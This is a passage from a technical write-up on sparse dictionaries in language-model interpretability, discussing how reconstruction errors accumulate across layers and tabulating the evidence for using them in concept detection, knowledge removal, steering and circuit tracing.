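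If the errors were perfectly correlated, however, their lengths would add instead of their variances, and the total error would have a variance of $(24\sqrt{0.2})^2 \approx 115$, nearly five times that of the stream. Real errors should fall between these two cases. The sum also leaves out the effect of each layer receiving an altered input and producing a different output, which the next dictionary then has to encode.

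Residual-stream dictionaries accumulate error differently. Each one replaces the whole stream with a reconstruction, so a later dictionary reconstructs the errors of earlier ones along with the rest of the stream and adds its own. Even so, ordinary dictionaries in the ReSAE experiments did less damage together than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because information lost at one layer can't be lost again at the next.

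Adding each reconstruction error back, as Ameisen and colleagues do in their traces, prevents the errors from damaging the model's output. The main concern is then how much of the output passes through the error nodes.

In Ge and colleagues' linear graphs, an active node's value is the sum of the contributions from the graph's starting points, so the share that comes from errors is easy to calculate. If an output of 5 gets 3.2 from word latents, 0.4 from position and 1.4 from errors, the errors account for 28% of it. Ge and colleagues remove the error nodes before looking for a circuit, which makes the graph readable but can also remove something the model needs. Marks and colleagues keep them, which at least shows where the explanation is incomplete.

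### The evidence by task

| Task | What is compared | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept | Layers of the residual stream | Karvonen and colleagues: probes on a few latents improve with depth. Kantamneni and colleagues: ordinary probes do best at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and usually beat dictionaries there | Moderate for the trend with depth; strong that ordinary probes are hard to beat |
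| Detecting a concept | Sites | Ambiguous words in one layer of GPT-2 small | Weak; no controlled probing comparison found |
| Removing knowledge | Layers of the residual stream | Karvonen and colleagues: best at earlier layers, near zero at the last one tested | Moderate; two models, one set of questions |
| Removing knowledge | Sites | No controlled comparison found | None |
| Steering towards or away from a theme | Layers of the residual stream | Laptev and colleagues: the best layer changes with the theme and the strength | Weak; strength and number of latents also vary |
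| Steering towards or away from a theme | Sites | No controlled comparison found | None |
| Tracing which component acted | Component outputs or residual stream only | The additive update, and Ge and colleagues' traces to particular heads and MLPs | Strong |
| Tracing accurately | Component outputs or residual stream only | No controlled comparison found | None |
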